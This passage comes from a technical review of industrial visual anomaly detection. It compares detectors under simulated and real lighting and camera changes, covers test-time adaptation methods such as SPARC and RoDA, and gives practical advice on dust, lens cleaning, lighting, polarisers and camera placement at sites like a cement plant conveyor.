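Suppose a model gives a scratch a score of 0.3 and a large reflection on the same part 0.6. Nothing on a good part exceeds 0.4. The reflection gives the scratched part the higher overall score, so the image AUROC is perfect. But any threshold low enough to mark the scratch also marks the whole reflection, so the AU-PRO is poor. A second model gives the scratch 0.5, the reflection 0.2, and a small speck on the good part 0.55. It wrongly ranks the good part above the scratched one, but a threshold of 0.5 marks the scratch and little else.

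Something similar to the reflection case may have happened with the vials. Under shift 1, the six-prototype model separated good vials from bad ones better (its image AUROC rose from 82.7% to 94.7%) but located the defects less well (its AU-PRO fell from 66.0% to 54.7%).

For the average over all products, though, the reversal comes from sheet metal, which has only four good pictures per condition. Both models had an image AUROC of 58.3% on sheet metal under shift 1, but the one-prototype model had fallen from 73.3%, while the six-prototype model had risen from 41.7%, which is worse than guessing. Without sheet metal, the six-prototype model would have lost about 4.4 points of image AUROC and the one-prototype model about 3.7, so the one-prototype model would have done better on both metrics.

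The AU-PRO result is better supported. Under shift 1, the six-prototype model did worse than the one-prototype model on six of the eight products. It also did worse on the private test sets, where the change from regular to mixed light lowered its AU-PRO by 6.1 points (34.5% to 28.5%), compared with 3.2 points for the one-prototype model (37.1% to 34.0%).

A factory needs a good image AUROC if it only wants to remove bad parts, but a good AU-PRO if it wants to trace a scratch to the machine that made it.

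## Whether simulated image damage predicts failure on real production lines

The MVTec AD 2 dataset contains photographs of the same products under several real lamps. Most researchers instead use software to damage clear test images, which is cheaper and provides an undamaged version of every damaged image for comparison. A factory that relies on such a test needs to know whether a model that fails it would also fail on the production line, and whether a model that passes is safe to install.

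### The usual measurement

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set the pattern in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to a standard photo collection at five levels of severity. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

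CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

CE is the corruption error for one kind of corruption, E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The final score is the average CE over the 15 corruptions. For example, if a model gets 20, 25, 30, 40 and 55% of foggy images wrong at the five severities, and AlexNet gets 50, 60, 65, 75 and 90% wrong, the model's error rates add up to 170 and AlexNet's to 340. The model's CE for fog is therefore 170/340, or 50%.

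A low corruption error (CE) may only mean that the model makes fewer errors on all images, foggy or clear. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also used a relative CE, which first subtracts the error rate on clean images at each of the five severity levels. If that rate is 10% for the model and 40% for AlexNet, fog adds 170 − 50 = 120 points to the model's total error and 340 − 200 = 140 to AlexNet's. The relative CE is 120/140, or 86%, so fog increases the newer model's error rate almost as much as AlexNet's.

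Neither the severity level nor the average score is easy to relate to factory conditions. "Severity 3" does not correspond to a known amount of dust or a known loss of lamp power. The average gives fog the same weight as poor focus, although an enclosed inspection camera may never be exposed to fog. The NRTK simulation toolkit is a partial remedy because, for some faults, the user enters physical properties of the camera, such as its focal length and aperture, instead of an abstract severity.

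### Eight detectors under simulated and real changes

Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, tested eight anomaly detectors under both simulated and real changes. The team works at Valeo and Intel. For the simulated changes, they used 12 products from three collections and altered each test image in one or two of these ways:

- They imitated a poor or moving camera with blur or noise.
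- They imitated a change in lighting by altering brightness, contrast and colour by up to 50%, or by adding shadows.
- They imitated a displaced camera by rotating the picture up to 5 degrees, cropping it or changing its perspective.

The real changes come from AeBAD, a collection of photographs of aero-engine blades that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made at Xi'an Jiaotong University and described in *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (2023). In its main part, one test set repeats the training conditions, and three others change the background, the lighting or the camera position. People moved actual lamps and cameras to make these changes, but in a laboratory rather than on a production line.

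The table gives image AUROC in percent. The real changes are an average over the three altered test sets.

| Detector | Before simulated changes | After | Loss | Before real changes | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 17.2 | 71.9 | 70.3 | 1.6 |
| Reverse distillation | 90.7 | 48.6 | 42.1 | 80.7 | 77.0 | 3.7 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 26.0 | 84.8 | 81.8 | 3.0 |
| CSFlow | 87.9 | 59.4 | 28.5 | 63.7 | 56.3 | 7.4 |
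| MSFlow | 87.9 | 53.6 | 34.3 | 62.2 | 50.7 | 11.5 |
| SimpleNet | 80.7 | 56.5 | 24.2 | 60.4 | 52.1 | 8.3 |
| DRAEM | 77.6 | 52.4 | 25.2 | 59.6 | 54.8 | 4.8 |
| GLASS | 86.3 | 55.9 | 30.4 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 17.1 |

Reverse distillation trains one network to reproduce another network's features on good parts, and marks a patch as defective when the reproduction fails. Under the simulated changes, it did no better than guessing. A factory that used this test to choose a detector would have rejected reverse distillation first, yet only two of the eight detectors lost less performance under the real changes.

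The two columns of losses have a rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With only eight detectors, a correlation of that size could easily occur by chance. PatchCore lost the least in both tests, which is some evidence that a simulated test can identify a robust method.

Baitieva and colleagues also report the share of good parts that a detector passes when it is allowed to miss at most 2% of bad ones. On eight products from the Real-IAD collection, the simulated changes reduced the share that PatchCore passed from 39.0% to 0.7%. A factory with that limit would have to send nearly every good part to a human inspector. On AeBAD, the share rose slightly, from 11.7% to 15.2%.

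One suggested reason for reverse distillation's poor result is that it uses the first layer of its network, which responds to fine detail, while PatchCore skips that layer. But MMR, a detector introduced with the AeBAD dataset, also uses the first layer and lost only 26 points, so the choice of layers can't be the whole explanation.

Averaging results over the three real changes obscures a large loss from moving the camera, which lowered scores by 10 to 15 points, while new lighting did almost no harm. Zhang and colleagues scored each AeBAD test set separately. Reverse distillation scored 82.4% in the training conditions, 84.3% with new backgrounds, 85.5% with new lighting and 71.9% from new camera positions. PatchCore scored 75.2%, 74.1%, 74.6% and 60.1% in the same order.

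In these results PatchCore lost 5.6 points on average and reverse distillation lost 1.8, the opposite order from Baitieva and colleagues' table. The two teams probably prepared the images or the detectors differently. If the order depends on such details, even a test with real changes doesn't establish which detector is more robust.

### Why the losses are not directly comparable

Reverse distillation's loss is 11 times as large in the simulated test as in the real one (42.1 divided by 3.7), but the table doesn't isolate the effect of simulation. The two tests use different parts, and AeBAD's training pictures already vary in scale, camera angle and background colour. A detector trained on such varied pictures should react less to further variation.

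The detectors also started closer to chance on AeBAD, so their scores had less room to fall. PatchCore started 41.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing in the simulated test and 21.9 points above it on AeBAD's blades. It lost 41% of that margin in the simulated test and 7% on AeBAD. The difference is still large, but nobody matched the strength of the simulated and real changes. A 50% cut in brightness may be far more than the change in AeBAD's lighting.

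Some simulated changes may make the labels wrong. Cropping can remove up to a fifth of an image, including a defect near the edge. The detector then receives an image with no visible defect, which the test still counts as defective.

The two tests are also scored differently. The simulated test uses a single AUROC for all images, each with its own random damage, while the AeBAD result is an average over three kinds of change. Suppose a detector scores good parts 1 and bad parts 3 in bright light, but scores good parts 4 and bad parts 6 in dim light. Its AUROC is 100% in each light alone. In an equal mixture of the two, bad parts in bright light score below good parts in dim light, so one in four pairs of a good and a bad part is in the wrong order, and the AUROC is 75%.

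Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, measured how much simulated changes in brightness and scale affect the detection of logical anomalies, such as a missing screw or two pins in a compartment meant for one, in five products. They left each test image unaltered, darkened it by 20, 40 or 60%, or shrank it by 5, 10 or 15%, all with equal probability. They avoided brightening because it can turn bright areas pure white, and zooming in because it can cut off parts at the edge.

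The table gives image AUROC in percent. The middle column scores each of the six altered conditions separately and averages them.

| Detector | Unaltered images | Each condition alone | Mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 75.0 | 68.1 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 85.6 | 62.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2 | 77.5 | 73.9 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 68.3 | 65.7 |
| New classifier, no overlap with the test | 93.2 | 92.8 | 92.5 |
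| New classifier, full training | 94.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 |

SALAD lost 34.1 points, 23.3 of them only from mixing lighting conditions. Part of reverse distillation's 42-point loss in the other study may have the same cause. A factory could recover much of SALAD's loss by setting a separate threshold for each lighting condition. That would help CSAD much less, because CSAD separates good parts from bad ones poorly even when all the images are equally dark.

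A fair test of simulation would use photographs of the same physical parts taken in normal conditions and again after a measured change, such as dimming a lamp to 70% power. Software would then apply a change of the same measured strength to the normal photographs. If each detector's score on the same metric fell by about as much on the simulated images as on the real ones, the simulation would be a good substitute for that change. MVTec AD 2 already has the real photographs needed to test simulated lighting changes this way.

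Until someone passes that test for a given fault, a detector's failure on simulated images is a good reason to examine it on real ones, but the size of the simulated performance drop is a poor predictor of the drop on the production line.

### When the training contains the test

In 2025, Pemula and colleagues published RobustAD, another inspection benchmark with real changes in conditions. Efe and Temizel relay its warnings that robustness to simulated changes may not carry over to real ones, and that training with a benchmark's own alterations can leak the test into the training. For example, if the test and training images are both darkened by 40%, a good score may only show that the model can handle that particular alteration. It might still fail when a real lamp fades, because real dim images are also noisier and less evenly lit.

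Efe and Temizel dealt with the leak by training their own detector twice. To create examples of faulty products, they gave a language model a written description of each product, and it proposed up to 20 ways to break the rules. An image editor then made these changes to photographs of good products, and people removed the failed edits. The detector is a classifier that learns to tell the edited pictures from the originals. Its anomaly score is the total probability it gives to the faulty classes, whereas PatchCore measures the distance from stored good examples.

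The full training included random darkening and shrinking over the same ranges as the test, while the second version left both out. Under the mixed conditions, the second version lost 0.7 points of accuracy and the full version lost 0.8, so this overlap between training and test does not explain why the classifier was robust. Including the overlapping alterations in training raised accuracy by about 1.7 points on both altered and unaltered images.

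The comparison with the other detectors is less even, because Efe and Temizel used those detectors as released, while the second version still trained on blurred, noisy, compressed and rotated images. They acknowledge that this training may have contributed to its robustness. On unaltered images, CSAD was 2.8 points better than even the fully trained classifier, so a factory with very stable conditions might prefer CSAD. Because the test only simulates changes, Efe and Temizel make no claim about real ones.

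Test images can also leak into training, less obviously, when researchers stop training at the highest test score. Baitieva and colleagues describe this practice as widespread. On a collection of real production images, they used separate validation images to choose the stopping point instead. SimpleNet scored 82.5% when it stopped after 12 rounds and 68.4% after the full 160. Since the stopping point changed the score by about 14 points, using test images to choose it can produce a misleading result. A factory can't choose it that way because it has no images of the parts it has yet to make.

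### Calibrating with eight good parts

A detector doesn't have to withstand every change in advance if the factory can adjust it afterwards. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using images from the new conditions. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses two to eight images of parts that someone has checked and found good.

SPARC divides the picture into a grid and treats each cell separately:

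1. It collects the features of that cell from the calibration pictures and calculates their average, μ.
2. It finds the directions in which the pictures differ from the average. Eight pictures give at most seven such directions.
3. It assumes that these differences come from the conditions and removes them from every new picture:

f′ = f − VVᵀ(f − μ).

Here f stands for the cell's features in the new picture, f′ for the corrected features, and V for the directions from step 2. For a detector with a memory bank, SPARC corrects the stored training features the same way and rebuilds the bank.

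In the earlier example with two features, a good patch was (100, 10) in normal light and (80, 8) in dim light, and a dim scratch was (80, 20). Suppose the calibration pictures show one good part in each light. Their average is (90, 9), and they differ along the line between the two good patches. The correction moves both good patches to (90, 9) and the scratch to about (88.8, 20.9). The scratch is now 11.9 away from the good patches, so a threshold can separate it from them again.

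Han and colleagues state that SPARC does not remove a change shared by all the calibration pictures. If both calibration pictures came from the dim light, they would match in brightness and SPARC would find nothing to remove. It therefore suits light that varies from picture to picture better than a lamp that has faded and stays dim.

PatchCore's image AUROC on MVTec AD 2 rose from 68.7% to 83.6% with eight pictures. The gain was 7.8 points with four pictures and 3.5 with two. On AeBAD, eight pictures added only 2.2 points, perhaps because the blades appear in different positions and SPARC needs each cell to show the same area of the part. The average gain across seven detectors on MVTec AD 2 was 18.3 points.

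Most of that gain disappeared in a stricter test. In the first test, a walnut from a calibration picture could also appear in a test picture with different lighting. When Han and colleagues removed every picture of the calibration scenes from the test, PatchCore gained 0.6 points instead of 14.8, and the average gain over the seven detectors fell to 1.6. In the first test, SPARC had probably removed features peculiar to the calibration walnuts, which made the same walnuts look more normal in the test pictures.

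Han and colleagues think the first test matches the intended use, in which a few parts from a batch calibrate the system for the rest. But the rest of a batch consists of other parts, so the smaller gain is the better guide for a factory. One detector, SubspaceAD, still gained 5.4 points in the stricter test and 6.7 points of AU-PRO at the 0.30 limit, so the method may be worth trying with that detector.

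As a control, the team also calibrated with good pictures from the training set, which brought almost no benefit. They conclude that SPARC's correction is specific to the new batch. However, the training pictures had neither the new lighting nor the same parts, so the control can't separate the effects of the two.

### Defective parts among the calibration pictures

SPARC treats any difference between its calibration pictures as harmless, so if one of the eight parts has a scratch, SPARC removes similar features from later parts. Han and colleagues tested this by swapping defective parts into the calibration set.

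| Defective parts among the eight | Change in PatchCore's image AUROC | Change in its AU-PRO (0.30 limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +14.8 | +2.9 |
| 1 | +11.7 | +1.2 |
| 2 | +8.0 | −1.5 |
| 3 | +2.6 | −2.1 |
| 4 | −1.7 | −4.2 |

These figures come from the easier test. In the stricter one, PatchCore gained only 0.6 points, so a single defective part might cancel the benefit. If 2% of parts are defective, defects occur independently, and nobody checks the parts, a set of eight has a 15% chance (1 − 0.98⁸) of including at least one defective part and only about a 1% chance of including two or more. But a blunt tool damages many parts in a row, so the real risk may be much higher when the factory most needs the inspection.

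Even with eight good parts, the correction removes some evidence of defects. On MVTec AD 2, about 12% of the squared deviation of defective patches from the calibration average lay in the directions that SPARC removes. If these deviations pointed in random directions, the share would be below 0.5%.

### Aligning new pictures with old ones

*Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RoDA, a method for adapting the network that produces the features. RoDA needs more pictures than SPARC, but nobody has to check them. It pairs patches from the new pictures with patches in a memory bank of good examples, then adjusts some of the network's settings to bring each pair closer together.

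Pairing each new patch with its nearest stored patch can produce wrong matches. Suppose the bank holds two patches with brightnesses of 100 and 75, and a weaker lamp turns them into 80 and 60. Both new patches are nearest to 75. RoDA instead uses optimal transport, which considers only pairings that use all the stored patches and finds the one with the smallest total distance. Pairing 80 with 100 and 60 with 75 gives a total of 20 + 15 = 35, while the other pairing gives 5 + 40 = 45. RoDA therefore chooses the first pairing, which is correct.

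A scratch in the new pictures is also matched to a patch in the bank, and training the network to represent the two similarly would teach it to treat scratches as normal. Liao and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping only the strongest matches, since defective patches often match weakly. They also add rotated copies of the new pictures so that any single defect has less influence. Neither measure helps much if the same scratch appears on every part.

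The team tested RoDA on two image datasets with simulated noise, poor focus, and changes in contrast and brightness, all at the highest of five severity levels. They adapted the network with 20% of the damaged test images and scored it on the other 80%. For the older dataset, MVTec AD, this means roughly 6 to 80 images per product. They report better results than earlier detectors and adaptation methods. But because all the damage was simulated, the result is weak evidence of how RoDA would handle an ageing lamp or a dusty cover on a real line.

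RoDA makes new images more like the old ones, so it can in principle correct a steady change that SPARC does not. This also makes it riskier on a camera whose lens is slowly getting dirtier.

### Adapting to a lens that gets dirtier

Suppose a film of oil reduces image contrast by 2% a day. After 30 days, about 55% of the contrast (0.98³⁰) is left, and a scratch that once differed from the surrounding metal by 20 grey levels differs by 11. A system without adaptation would probably start to reject good parts, and the false alarms would prompt someone to check the camera. Baitieva and colleagues note that, for this reason, most anomaly detectors could be used to detect changed conditions.

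A system that adapts every day keeps the scores of good parts low, so this warning may never come. Meanwhile, scratches fade in the pictures, and the factory misses more of them. To detect the problem, the factory has to compare each day's pictures with those from the day the camera was last known to be clean, because the change from one day to the next is only 2%, which is too small to reveal it.

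Testing only good parts can't show whether the system still finds defects. A factory could keep a few parts with known faint scratches and run them past the camera every shift, without using them for calibration. If the scratched parts' scores fall towards those of good parts, the system should stop adapting and alert someone to inspect the lens.

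## A conveyor belt in a cement plant, and what site maintenance can do

Besides using software that adapts to a dirty lens, a site can clean the lens, steady the light or move the camera. In *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11 on Raspberry Pi*, Bestari and Zulfa (2026) describe how dust and sunlight interfered with a system they tested for detecting conveyor belt damage at a cement plant in West Java, Indonesia. The belt carries clinker, the hot lumps that a mill later grinds into cement. A small tear can spread along the whole belt, which stops production and can cost tens of thousands of dollars to repair.

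### The belt trial

A two-megapixel Hikvision surveillance camera films the belt from above. It sends video to a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer with an added chip that speeds up neural networks. The detector, YOLOv11n, is the smallest model in its family and marks tears, holes, punctures and repair patches. A result takes 70 to 90 milliseconds to appear on screen. The belt runs at 2.5 metres per second, so it moves about 20 cm in that time.

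Bestari and Zulfa started with 1,233 images, 922 from a public collection of damaged belts and the rest from the plant. They made three altered versions of each training image, using changes such as blur, noise and brightness shifts of up to 25% either way. On the 231 validation images, the model had a precision of 74.2%, a recall of 73.0% and an mAP of 76.4% at an IoU of 0.5.

These scores are weak evidence of performance at the plant, since most of the validation images probably show other belts. Bestari and Zulfa set aside 115 more images for testing but report no scores for them. They also did not count how many defects on the running belt the system found and missed. The site trial mainly tested the computer, which ran in a sealed metal box without overheating or losing video frames.

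Cement dust on the belt and lens lowered the contrast between small punctures and the surrounding rubber, so the model sometimes missed them. The model also confused punctures with patches of dust. It recognised 88% of repair patches and 79% of tears. If the overall recall is a plain average over the four classes, recall for holes and punctures averaged a little over 60%.

Dust may not be the only reason. The public collection has 689 labelled tears but only 120 punctures and 42 holes, so the model had fewer examples of the small defects to learn from. The model also receives a picture only 320 pixels wide, a sixth of the camera's full width. If the picture spans 1.6 metres, a puncture 2 cm across is 24 pixels wide in the full image and 4 in the reduced one. Filming the same stretch of belt before and after washing it would show how much of the loss comes from dust.

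The same hardware may be fast enough to use sharper images. It processes about 10 images per second at a width of 640 pixels. The belt moves 25 cm between images at that rate, so a camera that sees a metre of belt would still photograph each puncture about four times.

Sunlight also overexposed parts of the picture where it met the shade of an indoor chute. Bestari and Zulfa say the camera's wide dynamic range of 120 decibels reduced this problem significantly, but they give no measurement. Cameras usually reach such a range by combining a short exposure with a long one. If the two are 10 milliseconds apart, the belt moves 2.5 cm between them, which could smear a small defect.

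The researchers tried only the sealed box and the wide-range camera. They also recommend air nozzles or wipers for the lens and a ring of LED lamps with polarised diffusers, but did not test them. Cleaning the lens would not uncover a hole in the belt that dust has filled. Conveyors usually have scrapers that clean the belt after it drops its load, so a camera placed just behind a scraper might capture more bare rubber.

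### Enclosures, air and wipers

A sealed enclosure keeps dust and water away from the electronics. Automation World's *How Industrial Vision Systems Beat Dust, Heat and Vibration to Stay Sharp* is an interview with John Sprinkle, an engineer at AutomationDirect, which supplies cameras rated IP65 and IP67. The 6 means no dust gets in, the 5 means the housing withstands water jets, and the 7 means it survives brief immersion. The ratings do not cover dirt on the outside of the window.

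An enclosure also traps heat. That helps in a cold store, but AutomationDirect's cameras have a limit of 50 °C, and the inside of a sealed housing beside a kiln could get hotter than that. The enclosure's window should be as close to the lens as possible, because in Park and colleagues' experiment, mud 5 cm from the lens did more harm than mud on a plate against the lens.

Cables and connectors need sealing as well. Ruff's *Evaluation of Devices to Prevent Construction Equipment Backing Incidents* describes trials in which the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health fitted reversing cameras costing about $1,100 to road maintenance trucks for months at a time. De-icing salt slightly corroded the camera's connectors, and one camera short-circuited internally during the winter. A radar on one truck failed when its exposed power terminals corroded.

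An air curtain blows compressed air across the window to deflect dirt before it lands. Laser Focus World's *AutoVimation air curtain for camera enclosures suits harsh environments* describes one that adds 10 mm to the enclosure's length and uses 50 to 100 litres of air a minute at 5 bar. Running continuously at 50 litres a minute, it uses 72 cubic metres of air a day, which takes about 7 kilowatt-hours if the compressor needs 0.1 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. Blowing for five seconds each minute, just before the camera takes a picture, would cut this to 0.6 kilowatt-hours. The article reports that the curtain kept oil mist and aluminium chips off the window in practical tests, but it gives no detection scores.

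Compressed air alone does little against dirt that has already stuck to the lens. Ruff tried a prototype nozzle that sprayed both air and washing fluid, and it worked well on road grime. He had not yet tested it on snow and ice, which can build up several centimetres thick on the back of a truck.

Wipers remove stuck dirt but can drag grit across the glass. Henkart, who writes for the lens supplier Commonlands, warns in *How to Clean a Camera Lens or Coated Optics* that cleaning in the wrong order turns dust into an abrasive, and that a scratched lens element generally means replacing the lens. Henkart recommends filtered compressed air first, then an anti-static brush if particles remain. Only smears and films need a damp wipe, made once in one direction. A site that uses wipers should therefore fit a cheap, replaceable window in front of the lens and wet it before wiping.

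A water-repellent coating might reduce the need for all of this. *Research on clarity technology for working face monitoring videos* reports that less coal dust and mist stuck to coated camera windows in a coal mine, but its abstract gives no figures.

Comparing these methods fairly requires the same dirt each time. *Design and Performance Evaluation of a Dust Contamination Simulation Test Apparatus* (2026) describes a machine that lays even, repeatable layers of dust on car cameras, because dusting by hand gives inconsistent results. A manufacturer could use it to measure a detector's recall through a clean window, a dusty one and one protected by an air curtain. No published trial appears to have made that comparison on an industrial site.

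### How often to clean

In Ruff's trials, how often a lens needed cleaning depended on conditions. In spring and summer, dirt on a dump truck's camera usually did not block much of the view, and cleaning the lens at the end of each shift was enough. In winter, on a truck that ploughed snow and spread sand, snow or grime covered the lens within a few miles, and mounting the camera higher did not help. Daily cleaning is too infrequent when a lens gets covered in minutes, so such a truck needs an on-board washer or a sensor that tolerates dirt. A radar in the trials worked reliably with a few millimetres of mud on parts of its antenna.

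These findings come from drivers' comments and direct observation. People watched the screens, so the trials don't show when a detector would have started to miss workers.

Labour is the main cost of a cleaning schedule. In IPVM's *How Long On Average Does It Take To Clean An IP Camera?*, installers' estimates range from about 3 minutes for an easily reached camera to 30 minutes, and longer where the job needs a lift. Workers spend much of the time moving between cameras. At 15 minutes each, 20 cameras take five hours, so cleaning them daily would take 35 hours a week.

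Henkart advises against cleaning optics unless someone has confirmed that they are dirty. A site can still keep a fixed schedule by checking every camera regularly and wiping only the dirty ones. Sprinkle uses a simple automatic check in which the camera monitors a background spot that stays clean and alerts the operator when the spot looks darker than a set value. A dirt detector like Valeo's could do the same job where no such spot exists.

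Checking a single spot can miss dust, because dust scatters light into the camera as well as blocking it. Suppose a film of dust lets through 80% of the light and adds 40 grey levels of haze. A white patch with a value of 200 stays at 200 (0.8 × 200 + 40), while a black patch with a value of 20 rises to 56. If a lamp loses a fifth of its output instead, the patches fall to 160 and 16. Checking both patches can therefore reveal the dust and distinguish it from a weak lamp, provided the camera's exposure is fixed.

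The check also has to include night footage, because a camera that produces acceptable images at noon may fail after dark. Many security cameras have infrared lamps, and dirt on the lens scatters this light into glare that can make the footage unusable (Campus Security Today, 2025).

To choose an interval, a site needs to know how quickly dirt lowers recall. A conveyor makes this easy to measure because the same damage keeps coming round. The following example is hypothetical. A plant knows of ten small punctures on a belt loop 400 metres long and has judged them safe to leave for now. At 2.5 metres per second, each one passes the camera every 160 seconds, or 540 times a day. With a clean lens, the system detects a puncture on 90% of passes. After five days without cleaning, the figure is 80%, a loss of 2 percentage points a day. If the plant accepts no less than 84%, the cleaning interval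 is

T = (R₀ − R_min)/r = (90 − 84)/2 = 3 days,

where R₀ is the recall with a clean lens, R_min the lowest acceptable recall and r the loss per day. In a dusty week the loss might be 3 points a day, which shortens the interval to two days. The plant should use the faster rate unless it measures every week.

The formula applies only to a steady loss, so it does not cover a sudden splash. Ten punctures are a small sample, however often they pass, and other defects may be harder to detect. If recall stays low after someone cleans the lens, the cause is elsewhere, such as dust on the belt. Cleaning can't raise recall above R₀, so if Bestari and Zulfa's 73% held with a perfectly clean lens, no cleaning schedule could meet a minimum of 84%.

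Some dirt survives even careful cleaning. *Outlier Detection Algorithm for Circle Fitting* (2025) describes a factory system that measures parts after they have been cleaned with special solutions. Tiny dust particles still stuck to the parts or the measuring glass and caused dark spots that shifted the detected edges. Where such small errors matter, software also has to reject the false edge points.

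### Lamps, filters and polarisers

Low sun can make an hour of footage unusable even if the lens is clean. In early 2024, Building 4.0 CRC's *Lighthouse Project #28* tested a computer vision system that counted the buckets of earth an excavator loaded at a railway construction site in Melbourne. On 18 March the system counted fewer buckets than human labellers did, 389 against 443, partly because sun glare on the lens prevented early-morning counts. On 15 March the sun hid the excavator for most of the hour after 7 am, but the system still counted too many buckets that day, 717 instead of 598, so a gap like this may not show in the daily total.

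The cheapest remedy is to point the camera away from the rising and setting sun. A hood also works when the sun is just outside the picture. For a small inspection area, Sprinkle describes an older solution, black panels that keep out daylight.

A coloured lamp with a matching filter can do the same without panels. A red filter that passes 50 of the roughly 300 nanometres of visible wavelengths would remove about five-sixths of the daylight but little of the light from a red lamp, making the lamp about six times as strong relative to the daylight. However, the camera loses colour information, so a model trained on colour images may need retraining. Bestari and Zulfa had converted 18% of their training images to grey, which might reduce this problem.

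Strobed lamps reduce blur. According to Sprinkle, some lamps can produce up to four times their normal brightness in short bursts, so the camera needs only a quarter of the exposure time. On the cement plant's belt, this would reduce the smear from 2.5 mm at a one-millisecond exposure to about 0.6 mm.

A diffuser spreads a lamp's light over a larger area, which softens shadows and bright reflections. It can also hide shallow damage, because a fine tear in dark rubber may be visible only by its shadow. A plant should therefore test both diffuse and low-angle light on defects in its own belts.

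Polarisers reduce glare from shiny surfaces. Light waves vibrate in many directions, and a polariser passes only light that vibrates in one of them. A mirror-like reflection largely preserves that direction, while scattering off a rough surface scrambles it. A polariser on the lamp and another on the lens, turned 90 degrees to the first, therefore block most of the glare and let through about half of the scattered light. Because the lamp's polariser has already removed half of the light, only about a quarter is left, which would cancel the fourfold gain from a strobed lamp. The polarised LED ring that Bestari and Zulfa recommend would need a second polariser on the lens to work this way.

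MVTec AD 2 and similar tests show how much changes in lighting can reduce a detector's performance, but not how much of that loss a hood, filter or polariser would recover on a working site. Neither the Melbourne trial nor the work at the cement plant tested this.

### Mounting and recalibration

Sprinkle prefers to mount a camera on the floor or on a separate structure rather than on a vibrating machine. Rubber blocks are less reliable because their effect is hard to predict. If a machine repeats a cycle, the camera can also take its picture when the machine vibrates least.

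Tilting a camera usually blurs its picture more than shifting it does. Suppose a camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and spans 80 degrees, or 24 pixels per degree. If the camera rocks by 0.1 degrees to either side 25 times a second, its fastest rotation is 2π × 25 × 0.1 = 15.7 degrees per second. An exposure of 10 milliseconds then smears the picture by almost 4 pixels. If the camera shifts by half a millimetre at the same rate without tilting, an object 10 metres away smears by only about a tenth of a pixel. A stiff bracket that prevents rocking is therefore more useful than one that only absorbs small shifts.

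A system that measures parts has to convert pixels into millimetres. To calibrate it, an operator photographs a printed grid with known spacing. According to Sprinkle, the calibration covers the lens, the light and the background together, so a change to any of them requires a new calibration. If a replacement lens magnifies 2% more than the old one, the system will measure a 50 mm part as 51 mm until someone recalibrates it.

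Many users also pass a part with known dimensions through the system at the start or end of every shift. This reveals a wrong scale but not a drop in recall. To detect a drop in recall, the site needs parts or images with known defects. The site should run both checks after any change of lens or lamp.

### When the camera itself wears out

Cleaning does not fix scratches, and repeated cleaning may add more. A replaceable window also helps here because it is cheaper to replace than a lens. Acrylic windows scratch more easily than glass, but food factories often use them because broken glass could get into the food.

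Vibration can loosen a lens and let its focus drift. The edge between the black and white test patches then gets wider in the image. If it spans two pixels after installation and six a year later, someone should refocus and lock the lens, then recalibrate the system.

Cleaning the lens and the window does not remove every spot. *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025) explains that in cameras with interchangeable lenses, dust can settle on the protective layer in front of the sensor during a lens change. These spots stay in the same place and accumulate until someone cleans the sensor. Replacing a faulty lens in a dusty hall can therefore add new spots.

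Sensors also develop faulty pixels over time. With the lens covered, a pixel stuck at a bright value appears as a dot in a black picture. Software can record its position and replace its value with one based on neighbouring pixels. A single faulty pixel matters little in a system like the one at the cement plant. If software shrinks the picture by averaging blocks of 6 × 6 pixels, a pixel stuck at 255 on rubber with a value of 60 raises the block's average by only about 5 grey levels. A faulty pixel matters more in an inspection camera used to find defects a few pixels wide.

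Augustine, Schwab and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving*, study manufacturing defects in camera modules. Years of use on a site may cause different defects. Comparing old cameras side by side with new ones of the same model would show how much wear worsens detection.

### Blocked views

A container can hide a worker even from a clean camera in good light. In the Melbourne trial, the software missed people in 17 to 57% of cases where they were present, depending on the day. On 18 March it counted 48 people across the sampled pictures, while the human labellers counted 124. In one example from another day, only a small part of a worker's hat was visible. The trial's report suggests that errors increased at busy times because objects overlapped, but some missed workers were distant, blurred or in shadow. Moving the camera would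 help with only some of these cases.

The height of a camera determines how much an obstacle hides. Suppose a camera is on a 6-metre mast and the far side of a container 3 metres high is 12 metres away. The line of sight over the container reaches the ground 24 metres from the mast, so the container hides 12 metres of ground. It completely hides a worker 1.8 metres tall who stands within 4.8 metres behind it, and partly hides the worker over the remaining distance. With a 12-metre mast, the container hides only 4 metres of ground, and it completely hides the worker only within 1.6 metres. However, people look smaller from the higher mast, and the camera is harder to clean.

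Planners can treat the choice of positions as a coverage problem. They divide the site into cells and give each cell a weight for its importance. They then look for the positions and directions that maximise

Σ wⱼcⱼ, subject to P·n ≤ B.

Here wⱼ is the weight of cell j, and cⱼ is 1 if at least one camera covers that cell and 0 otherwise. P is the price of a camera, n is the number of cameras, and B is the budget.

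The following small example has three possible positions. A container hides the excavation from cameras A and C.

| Area | Weight | Camera A | Camera B | Camera C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excavation | 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Truck route | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gate | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Material store | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Empty ground | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |

Camera A covers 7 of the 10 points, or 70%. Adding camera C leaves coverage at 70%, although C is as good as A on its own. Adding B, the worst of the three on its own, raises coverage to 100%.

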